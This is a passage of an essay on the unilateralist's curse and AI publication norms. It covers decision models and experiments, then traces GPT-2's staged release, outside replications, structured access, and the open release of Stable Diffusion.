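The calculations so far assume independent errors, but people who study the same technology read the same papers and rely on the same tests, so their errors are rarely independent. This correlation weakens the curse. If all their errors were identical, they would all make the same decision, and the chance of a harmful release at V = −1 would be 16% however many actors there were. If half of the variance in their errors came from a common source, the chance with five actors would be about 41%, compared with 58% if their errors were independent.

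Shared evidence also weakens the main remedy for the curse. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that members of a jury or an expert panel usually judge the same body of evidence, which violates the independence assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not help.

Suppose five actors share a bias that makes them all overrate an initiative by 1.5, on top of their individual errors. With V at −1, each now favours the initiative 69% of the time, and a majority favours it 83% of the time. A larger group would be even more likely to approve it. Voting cancels out individual errors but not a shared bias, so it would not make a group of developers much safer if they all stood to gain from optimism.

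### When one actor can stop a good initiative

Any one actor can spoil an initiative that needs everyone's cooperation, as a single veto can in the Security Council. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead.

The calculation is the same as in the original case, with the signs reversed. If V is +1, each actor wrongly objects 16% of the time, so with five actors there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks a good initiative.

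The spoiler case is Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy with more than two bureaus. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) looked for the best rule between the extremes, working out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given the harm from each kind of mistake and the cost of evaluating a project. Anyone who considers wrongful release much worse than wrongful secrecy should want a demanding rule, but unanimity is an extreme choice. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* reports that earlier studies found unanimity poor at combining what members know, but offers a partial defence of it. When members care about how their own vote looks or feels, they may vote carelessly under majority rule, because a single vote seldom settles the matter. Under unanimity all members share the responsibility equally, which can encourage them to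 tell each other the truth.

### The principle of conformity and how to follow it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors who care about the common good and can each start or spoil an initiative should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The principle does not specify how, but the paper describes several methods. The table compares their results in the model for five actors with independent errors.

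| Rule | Harmful initiative (V = −1) goes ahead | Beneficial initiative (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 0 | 58% | over 99% |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One actor, picked in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote decides | 3% | 97% |
| The average estimate decides | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | under 1% | 42% |

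Pooling information works best here, because actors who share their data and reasoning can act on a joint estimate that is better than any individual's. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot continue to disagree, but real people start from different assumptions and often disagree even after seeing the same evidence. The actors also may not know who the others are. When the question is whether to reveal a dangerous fact, discussing it with every potential publisher also spreads the fact.

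An actor that can't consult anyone can still reason that its decision matters only if nobody else acts, which happens only if the others are less enthusiastic. So before it goes ahead, it should judge the initiative on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Sensible bidders in an auction do something similar when they bid less than their own estimate of the item's value, a practice known as bid shading.

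Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires. They assume that the true values of initiatives are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1, that the actors' errors have the same variance, and that all the actors know this and use the same threshold. Two actors should then act only on estimates above 0.54, and four actors only on estimates above 1, which is as large as a typical error. Even a small group should therefore be much more careful than a sole decision-maker.

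Actors seldom have the facts this calculation requires: how many others could release the same thing, how accurate their judgement is and whether they are making the same adjustment. If one of five actors raises its threshold to 1 and the rest continue as before, the chance of the harmful release falls only from 58% to 51%. The definition of the principle takes this into account, since it is based on what would lift the curse if everyone complied. An individual actor can follow the principle and still not prevent the release.

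Conditioning on being the most optimistic is more useful for deciding when to act. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that an actor who moves long before its peers has some evidence that it has moved too early. The actor can use this evidence without knowing the exact number of its peers or the size of their errors.

Actors can also leave the decision to somebody else. They only have to change their behaviour, not their minds, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would remove the group's bias, such as their example of letting only the tallest person able to start the initiative decide. Nobody should adopt that rule, though, because the table shows that one person's errors are unbiased but large. A more practical option is to defer to existing laws and customs, or to procedures such as the screening of papers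 that journals adopted in 2003. But where the technology crosses borders, deferring to national law recreates the problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides.

The other option is a majority vote, which in effect follows the median opinion, so one extreme estimate cannot decide the outcome. If the actors cannot organise a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it expects most of the others to approve. Imagined votes are less reliable than real ones because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. Imagined votes still help if the most optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic.

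### Whether rational actors escape the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, examines whether the curse is a problem only for people who reason badly, since good reasoners would condition on being decisive. It applies earlier work on juries by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In its model, publishing a paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each actor gets a private impression that is right with some fixed probability, such as 75%.

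Suppose three such actors each publish whenever their own impression is favourable, and one of them has a favourable impression. Its choice matters only if the other two stay silent, which they would do only if their impressions were unfavourable. With two unfavourable impressions and one favourable, the chance that publication is good is 25%, so the actor should stay silent. Acting on one's own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no actor would want to change its strategy given what the others do.

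But if everyone reasons this way and always stays silent, an actor can learn nothing from the others' silence about what they think, so it should go back to trusting its own impression and publish. This reasoning is circular until the actors randomise. With fifteen actors, each should publish with a probability of about 15% when its impression is favourable.

The post's formulas also give the error rates for this case. If fifteen actors follow their impressions, at least one publishes a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they randomise in the best way, that figure falls to 43%, but they now fail to publish a beneficial paper 18% of the time. Averaged over harmful and beneficial papers, they are then wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for one actor deciding alone and less than 2% for a majority vote of all fifteen.

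In this model, rational actors avoid near-certain disaster, but fifteen who cannot communicate do slightly worse than any one of them would alone. Most of the benefit comes from talking to each other rather than from reasoning in isolation. The post accepts the original theorem, which applies to actors who follow their own judgement without adjusting for the others.

### What people do in experiments

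Few researchers have tested the unilateralist's curse directly. The main study, *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Some participants were doctors, AI researchers, lawyers, judges or elected policymakers, who read about situations in which they could impose a risky event on others. Members of the public played games for money.

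Participants usually imposed the event too often. They tended to go ahead when the expected result looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes passed up an option that looked good. This aversion reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

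Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, describes one of the games and reproduces it as a computer simulation. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. If any member chooses B, the whole group gets box B; otherwise it gets box A. Each player receives a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and decides in advance how reliable a hint favouring B must be to act on it. By Baldava's approximation of the experimental data, players in groups of three playing for one cent required a reliability of about 76%, and the best threshold was about 75%. In groups of forty, players required about 77%, but the best threshold was 96%.

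People thus played well in small groups but hardly adjusted to large ones. If everybody in a group of forty used a threshold of 77%, the group would wrongly open box B about nine times in ten when the prize was in A, compared with about one time in twenty at the best threshold. Raising the prize to a dollar made players about four percentage points more cautious, which is too little to help a large group and more caution than a group of three needs.

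The results support the central claim of Bostrom and colleagues for groups larger than a handful, but less clearly for two or three leading developers who know the public is watching them. Results from scenarios and small prizes are also weak evidence of how executives who have spent a billion dollars on a model would behave.

Research on auctions offers some further evidence. Economists explain the winner's curse with a theory called cursed equilibrium, in which people understand how others behave but overlook how that behavior depends on what others know. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) describes a parameter that measures this oversight and is zero for a fully rational bidder. A naive unilateralist makes the same mistake when it ignores what its rivals' restraint implies about what they know.

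*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits a 1994 experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, in which people bid for an item whose seller knew more about its value. In a version designed to produce the winner's curse, bids averaged 3.78, while the rational bid was about 3. In a mirror version, people bid 0.74 when the rational bid was about 1, an error economists call the loser's curse. When neither effect was present, bids averaged 2.03, very close to the rational 2. People ignored what the other side's behaviour revealed, which made them too eager in one situation and too timid in the other, as one would expect from the unilateralist and spoiler cases.

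Experience seems to help actors make rational decisions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that companies' bids in US federal lease auctions were impressively rational. Those companies bid repeatedly and learn what each lease was worth. A laboratory or AI developer that publishes something dangerous gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

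### Mavericks, Galileo and Ellsberg

Many people in the history of science did something valuable while most of their contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues raised this objection to their own principle in 2013. They admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun, and they called the implication embarrassing. They left Galileo out of the published version in 2016 but still conceded that following the principle throughout history might have made the world worse.

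They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who did harm. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful by accident. If scholars in past centuries deferred too much to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have moved them closer to the right balance. The 2013 paper adds that humanity may simply have been lucky. This is more plausible if the many bets were not separate but amounted to one large bet on science and innovation, which succeeded.

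Which of these replies is right affects what people should do now. If past mavericks were just lucky, there is no reason to rely on more luck, and the principle still holds. But if they were correcting for too much deference, removing the curse while the deference remains would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the deference has faded, at least in science, because scientists now win honours for originality and being first. The French physicists of 1939, who worried that others would publish before them, fit that description. But people can still defer too much inside a company or a government, so the right reply probably differs between institutions.

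Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case than Galileo because he leaked secrets. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that he could have imagined a larger electorate, including the American public, which might well have voted for disclosure.

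This defends Ellsberg but weakens the principle somewhat, because an actor who can choose whose opinions count can often find a group that agrees with it. The staff of *The Progressive* could have appealed to opponents of nuclear secrecy around the world, and a company that wants to publish a model could appeal to everyone who would like to use it for free.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues discuss who should get a vote but do not settle the question. The simplest rule is to count everyone able to act, since they are usually easy to identify. But under this rule, three actors could decide something that affects millions of people, nearly all of whom object. The rule also gives no vote to organisations that could have developed the technology but chose not to because they thought it too dangerous, so the electorate leans towards people who favoured the technology from the start.

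A wider vote is hard to hold when the decision is whether to release a secret. Outsiders cannot judge the secret without learning it, and once they have learned it, there is little left to decide. The 2013 paper proposes that insiders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret, but the result again depends heavily on the insiders' own judgment.

Some capable actors should arguably be excluded too. Suppose that four of five countries agree to respect a vote on altering the climate, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. Letting the fifth country vote would give it influence over the others without requiring it to give anything up. Excluding it may encourage it to accept the rules, but it can still proceed alone, because a vote cannot bind a country that does not consent. The same weakness defeated Szilard's plan in 1939.

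### Whether the curse is mostly good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than the historical objection. It argues that many forces already discourage people from acting alone, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment, the loss of funding or promotion, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. A general rule of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. Where special caution makes sense, as with weapons technology, the essay argues that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals cause only a small part of the harm. It concludes that opponents of an initiative should argue about its specific risks instead of appealing to the curse.

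The point about existing obstacles is a good one, and the model partly supports it. If all the actors are too pessimistic, a rule that lets the most optimistic one decide can bring the group closer to the right answer. The essay's historical examples are less convincing. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman rescued people from the Nazis and from American slavery, but their opponents did not share their goals, so their success is weak evidence about disagreement among people with shared goals. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a missile warning was false, became famous for holding back. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, proposed something that any hospital could try and then abandon.

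The claim that people already understand the dangers also does not fit the publication cases well. In 1939, physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was years away, and in 2011, virologists and biosecurity experts disagreed about the risk of the H5N1 papers. In both cases, somebody had to decide whether to publish before specific arguments had settled the dispute.

In replies to the essay, one reader also argued that earlier inventors mostly changed when a technology arrived, whereas some modern technologies could end history or secure it, which makes a single mistake far more serious. Another answered that people in every age have thought their own time exceptional. A third suggested the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". The idea is that a group judges best when its members form opinions independently, so people should feel free to disagree in argument but wait for broad agreement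 before acting. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and it addresses the worry that conformity would suppress new ideas. It does not help when the new idea is itself dangerous and discussing it means publishing it.

### If actors do not share a goal

The model assumes that all actors want the same thing. If one of them expects a private gain worth 1 from release, this in effect lowers its threshold from 0 to −1, so harmful releases become more frequent. Private gain undermines the remedies more than the formula. A company that releases to keep up with a rival has no reason to ask whether it is the most optimistic actor, because it isn't releasing out of optimism. Disagreement about values causes a similar problem. Two actors may predict the same consequences and still disagree about whether they are good, in which case there is no true V for them to estimate.

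Conformity can also strengthen groups that others would prefer to see divided. In an example from the 2013 paper, each boss of a criminal cartel can destroy it by walking out. Society is worse off if the bosses learn to defer to the majority instead of acting on impulse. A similar case would be a few companies that agree to withhold a technology from the public for everyone's safety but continue to sell access to it themselves. Their agreement might both prevent the unilateralist's curse and protect their profits.

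### Where the curse matters most

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but asks how often anyone needs it. He thinks society already copes with many such situations. For example, a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Most new businesses fail, but the economy benefits from people optimistic enough to start them. Even with geoengineering, he expects governments to negotiate at length before anyone acts.

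In these examples, something prevents one actor's enthusiasm from causing harm. Armstrong therefore looks for situations where that protection is missing, and he finds three. The first is disasters that are extremely bad but rare. Institutions have little experience of them to learn from, and experts who must rely on theory instead of data will disagree widely. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists defended their projects with safety reviews designed for ordinary research. The second is poorly regulated areas. Nobody could stop the inventors of leaded petrol in the 1920s, so they should have taken much more care themselves. The third is new technologies, which often have no rules at all. A large technology company can release one to a huge number of people before regulators react.

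Armstrong wrote that future artificial intelligence would combine all three problems, but he explicitly excluded the AI of 2016. Less than three years later, OpenAI decided that a text-generating program might be too dangerous to publish in full.

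## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued a given text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs in almost any style. It also made errors such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI nevertheless warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's size, and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

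OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It thought AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, as biologists and security researchers already had. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, much as the biologists of 1974 had paused until Asilomar. It also admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. Withholding the model could only limit how many organisations could do so at first, and give people some time to talk.

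In May, OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" for its approach.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | A technical report and a model-sharing contract |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

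Synced (2019) reported the last release on the day it happened, 264 days after the announcement.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how people were using the small model, and how soon others would publish something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* stated that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change the plan for the largest one. The review could therefore have stopped the next release, unlike Moonshot's review in 2026, when the company fixed the release date in advance. OpenAI did not say how serious a finding would have to be to change the plan.

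### What OpenAI and its partners learned between releases

Four institutions studied the larger models before the public could download them. Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

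*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) summarises the contract OpenAI drew up for its research partners. Partners could use GPT-2 only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. These terms reduced the risk of a leak, but they also gave OpenAI some control over what its evaluators could publish.

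The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small gap between the 774-million version and the full model made the company more willing to publish the full model. Many participants noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, which suggests that fewer mistakes would not have made GPT-2 much more persuasive.

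Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. The resulting models produced propaganda fairly consistent with each ideology. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had.

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but they had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion. They found no malicious code and, by November, no strong evidence of misuse. These findings were reassuring mainly about amateurs, because OpenAI could not observe skilled criminals or intelligence agencies in this way. Solaiman and colleagues also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

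Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its best detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half of the samples were human-written. On a website where 1,000 of 100,000 posts came from GPT-2, a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind would catch 950 generated posts and wrongly flag 4,950 human ones, so fewer than one in six flagged posts would be generated. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A forger could also fine-tune the model to evade detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%.

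### OpenGPT-2 and Connor Leahy

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. Several developers had copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face held back a large conversational model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first published only the smaller versions of Grover, a model they had built to study machine-written fake news. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

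In late August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica with 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, estimated that the computing power would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it. The students had never worked on language models before. They adapted the code for Grover, another language model, and collected web pages much as OpenAI had described. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as the original.

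The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, but that an "overwhelming number" of people could copy it. They also thought that large language models were the best tool for recognising machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. Their success strongly supported the claim about copying. But most of the people who could have trained such a model had not, and the students' release meant they no longer needed to.

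Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had nearly done the same in June. He had trained what he believed was a full replica, also on computers that Google lent him. On 6 June he announced he would release it on 1 July, explained his reasons in a long essay, and asked readers to convince him he was wrong. On 13 June he said he would keep it private.

*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post with the same title as Leahy's second essay, quotes his account of why he changed his mind. The post reports that OpenAI staff talked with him for an hour and told him more about the possible dangers, but he still planned to publish. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety group, then persuaded him not to. Leahy came to think that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed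 to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

The post presents this as an escape from the unilateralist's curse. Leahy did much of what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. He explained his reasoning, consulted people before acting, and went along with OpenAI's decision while still believing most of his original argument. But he reported that many of the people who replied, "maybe even a majority", fully supported release, so he might well have published if he had counted the replies. He deferred to OpenAI because he wanted the norm to survive, even though he doubted that GPT-2 needed it.

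Leahy also gave up less by withholding his replica than it first appeared. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) admitted that his tests had been faulty and that the replica was much weaker than GPT-2. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the replica 109.47. He doubted that the replica was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had published. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message.

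OpenAI's delay held through June because the one outsider who had announced a release changed his mind, and his model would not have ended the delay anyway. The delay failed in August because two other people had a working model and wanted to publish it. OpenAI did not know how many other groups could do the same.

Poor communication made this worse. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI could seldom find out how far other replication efforts had got. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators and failed. They wanted technical details rather than advice on whether to publish, so a reply might have changed nothing. But OpenAI lost a chance to make its case to them, as it had to Leahy.

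### Publicity, unequal access and the case for a norm

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academics in the field were mostly negative, saying the model was nothing special and OpenAI had withheld it to attract attention. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce its work. Mark Riedl called the affair "a win-win-win for OpenAI", saying it had done good work, made the work look more impressive by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

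OpenAI gained publicity, whatever it intended. Its eventual release of the full model suggests it didn't want to keep GPT-2 for itself, but a company seeking attention could have done the same.

The complaint about access is easier to assess. Researchers build on each other's trained models, and EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that Google's language model BERT had led to a wave of new research within half a year of its publication. EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model, and objected that a respected laboratory had made a "unilateral decision" to break with openness. OpenAI gave four institutions early access, while thousands of other researchers had to wait or find the money to train their own models. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that private sharing could be unfair to researchers with little computing power, and noted that each additional partner increased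 the risk of a leak.

EFF's wording raises a problem with the term "unilateral". OpenAI acted alone but could not stop others from publishing a similar model. However, for a university department without $50,000 or a generous sponsor, OpenAI's decision was effectively final until someone else published one.

Supporters of the delay cared less about GPT-2 than about later models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* later recalled that people in AI policy had mostly welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms, even if this model was not especially risky. In October 2019, with the final release expected any day, CNAS's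 *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* also called for such norms.

In November 2019, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its release schedule for GPT-2 to give researchers "a test case of a full staged release process". This was almost the only argument left for the delay, the last stage of which could hardly have prevented any misuse because attackers already had substitutes.

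### Judging the delay with hindsight

GPT-2 proved far less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a comparable model for about $20, and that much larger ones were freely available. He also quoted Jack Clark, who had helped make the release decision at OpenAI and compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

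The harmless outcome does not prove that the staged release was foolish, because in February 2019 nobody had much experience with programs that wrote convincing prose, and waiting nine months did society fairly little harm. Nor does it prove that the procedure worked. Misuse may have been rare because people had time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never much use to spammers, who still had to check its output. The second explanation seems more likely, since OpenAI found it difficult to produce convincing messages consistently without much human supervision.

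A fairer test is whether the reviews could have led to a different decision. OpenAI gathered evidence and published much of it, including results that made release look riskier. But it weighed a long list of factors without saying in advance which results would stop a release, so outsiders could not tell whether it was following the evidence or a timetable. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the field urgently needed better ways to make such decisions. By then OpenAI was working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, but the field agreed on no firm rules that year.

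### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker privately and publishes the details once the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure" after this custom. Gokaslan used the same comparison against OpenAI, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised the delay because he thought such models were harmless. When his team later published one in full, he said the models were dangerous and defenders therefore needed access to them.

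Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison was sound. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and on whether they can use it. Attackers gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply a published result but not to produce it. Publication protects people only if defenders can use the knowledge, enough of them work on the problem, a good solution exists, and they can get it to everyone at a reasonable cost.

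Software flaws do well on these criteria. Attackers may easily find the same flaw, programmers can often fix it within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to millions of computers. Other kinds of knowledge do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing details of a virus does little to help defenders if nobody can make a vaccine against it.

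Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings fewer security benefits in AI than in software, and GPT-2 is a good example. No software update could stop people from believing plausible stories, and the detectors were too inaccurate to use alone. OpenAI's results also weakened the argument that defenders needed the generator itself. OpenAI detected GPT-2's writing more accurately by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, than by fine-tuning a GPT-2 model of similar size. Training that detector required samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI could publish without the weights. Defenders needed the model to prepare for fine-tuned versions, but the partners could study those under contract.

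The most debatable part of the framework is how it treats substitutes. Researchers often say that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, and the Brown students' argument was partly of this kind. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard this and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group publishes because it expects its rivals to, the prediction comes true. But a group that knows a rival will publish next week gains almost no safety by waiting, and it delays the benefits. The rule works best where restraint by one group makes restraint by others more likely, as Leahy hoped his would.

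Shevlane and Dafoe also limited their analysis to deliberate misuse. They noted that the general benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, could outweigh a loss of security.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model from some of these factors and called GPT-2 the standard example of using time as a policy tool. In the model, a group without access finds a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). That probability is also the average share of the language model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for the group at that date. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the shares after one year are 39% and 50%. For amateurs who would never find a substitute on their own, the share is 100%.

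Withholding therefore mainly delays amateurs, and it can delay defenders more than it delays the most capable attackers. The rates are assumed, not measured, but the pattern fits GPT-2. OpenAI expected its delay to affect mostly attackers with low or moderate skill, and the people who complained most were researchers who lacked the means to train their own model.

### Structured access

OpenAI took a different approach in 2020 with GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, offering only hosted access to approved customers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, which usually combines hosted access with deliberate limits on who can use the model and for what.

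The argument depends on a model being both information and a tool. Withholding some of the information rarely prevents bad uses without also preventing good ones, because a person who knows enough to run a model can usually run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers discovered this when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies, without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Anyone who could find that code elsewhere could use the chatbot without restriction, and everyone else could not use it at all. With a hosted service, the developer keeps the information and can limit how people use the tool.

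Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. A developer could prevent medical diagnosis, for example, by removing medical texts from the training data or by screening out customers who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. Both kinds work better when the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can also withdraw an ability that later proves harmful. Outside researchers could still examine a model's internal workings by running approved tests remotely.

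One objection to structured access is that it gives technology companies considerable power. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI had partly commercial reasons for hosting GPT-3, and suggested that governments or other outside bodies could regulate access or make the decisions themselves. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes special access for academics under standard rules, perhaps run by a public body, but warns that such programmes could deepen inequalities between researchers. GPT-2's four partnerships had already raised this problem on a small scale.

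Structured access lets a developer withdraw a model after release, but it does not stop anyone else from training a similar model and publishing the weights. In 2020 Leahy, who had kept his replica of GPT-2 private to protect a norm, wondered with some friends whether they could build their own GPT-3. By the time of The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, they were leading a project called GPT-Neo to train a model of that type and release it as open source.

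In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published voluntary joint principles for deploying language models. They recommended that companies prohibit harmful uses and enforce the ban, test models for unintended harms, and share what they learned about safety. All three companies already sold hosted access to their models, so following the principles required few changes. Developers who preferred to publish their weights had not signed.

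## 2022 to 2024: Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and the argument over marginal risk

In 2022, OpenAI and Google both had programs that turned a written description into a realistic picture, and both restricted access. In the spring, OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Google published only a paper about its program, Imagen, although human judges preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL·E 2's. Google's researchers explained in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) that people could use such programs for harassment and misinformation. Some of Imagen's training pictures also came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an audit had found pornography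 and racist slurs.

The start-up Stability AI was more willing to publish. In August it gave its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL·E 2 from depicting public figures. On 22 August Stability AI let everyone download the weights. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing".

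Stable Diffusion needed about seven gigabytes of graphics memory, so it ran on an ordinary gaming computer. Its licence made users responsible for using it ethically and legally. The software came with a classifier that removed unwanted images, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* noted that users could readily adjust it. OpenAI's filters ran on OpenAI's own servers, so users couldn't change them.

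The companies that restricted access to their own models had helped Stability AI more than they intended. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited insights from DALL·E 2 and Imagen. It also said the training images had been filtered using a tool built on CLIP, a model OpenAI had published that links images to text. Much of the method was public, though Stability AI still needed a cluster of 4,000 processors to train the model.

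OpenAI dropped DALL·E 2's waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI credited better filters and lessons from real use. A news story reposted as *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022) put the decision in the context of more accessible rivals, including Midjourney, which had opened to the public in July. Competition may well have hurried OpenAI, but a month before Stable Diffusion came out it had started inviting a million people, so it was probably heading that way already. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2's weights private, but Stability AI's release meant that people who wanted a capable image generator without OpenAI's filters could now get one elsewhere.

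### What people did with open image models

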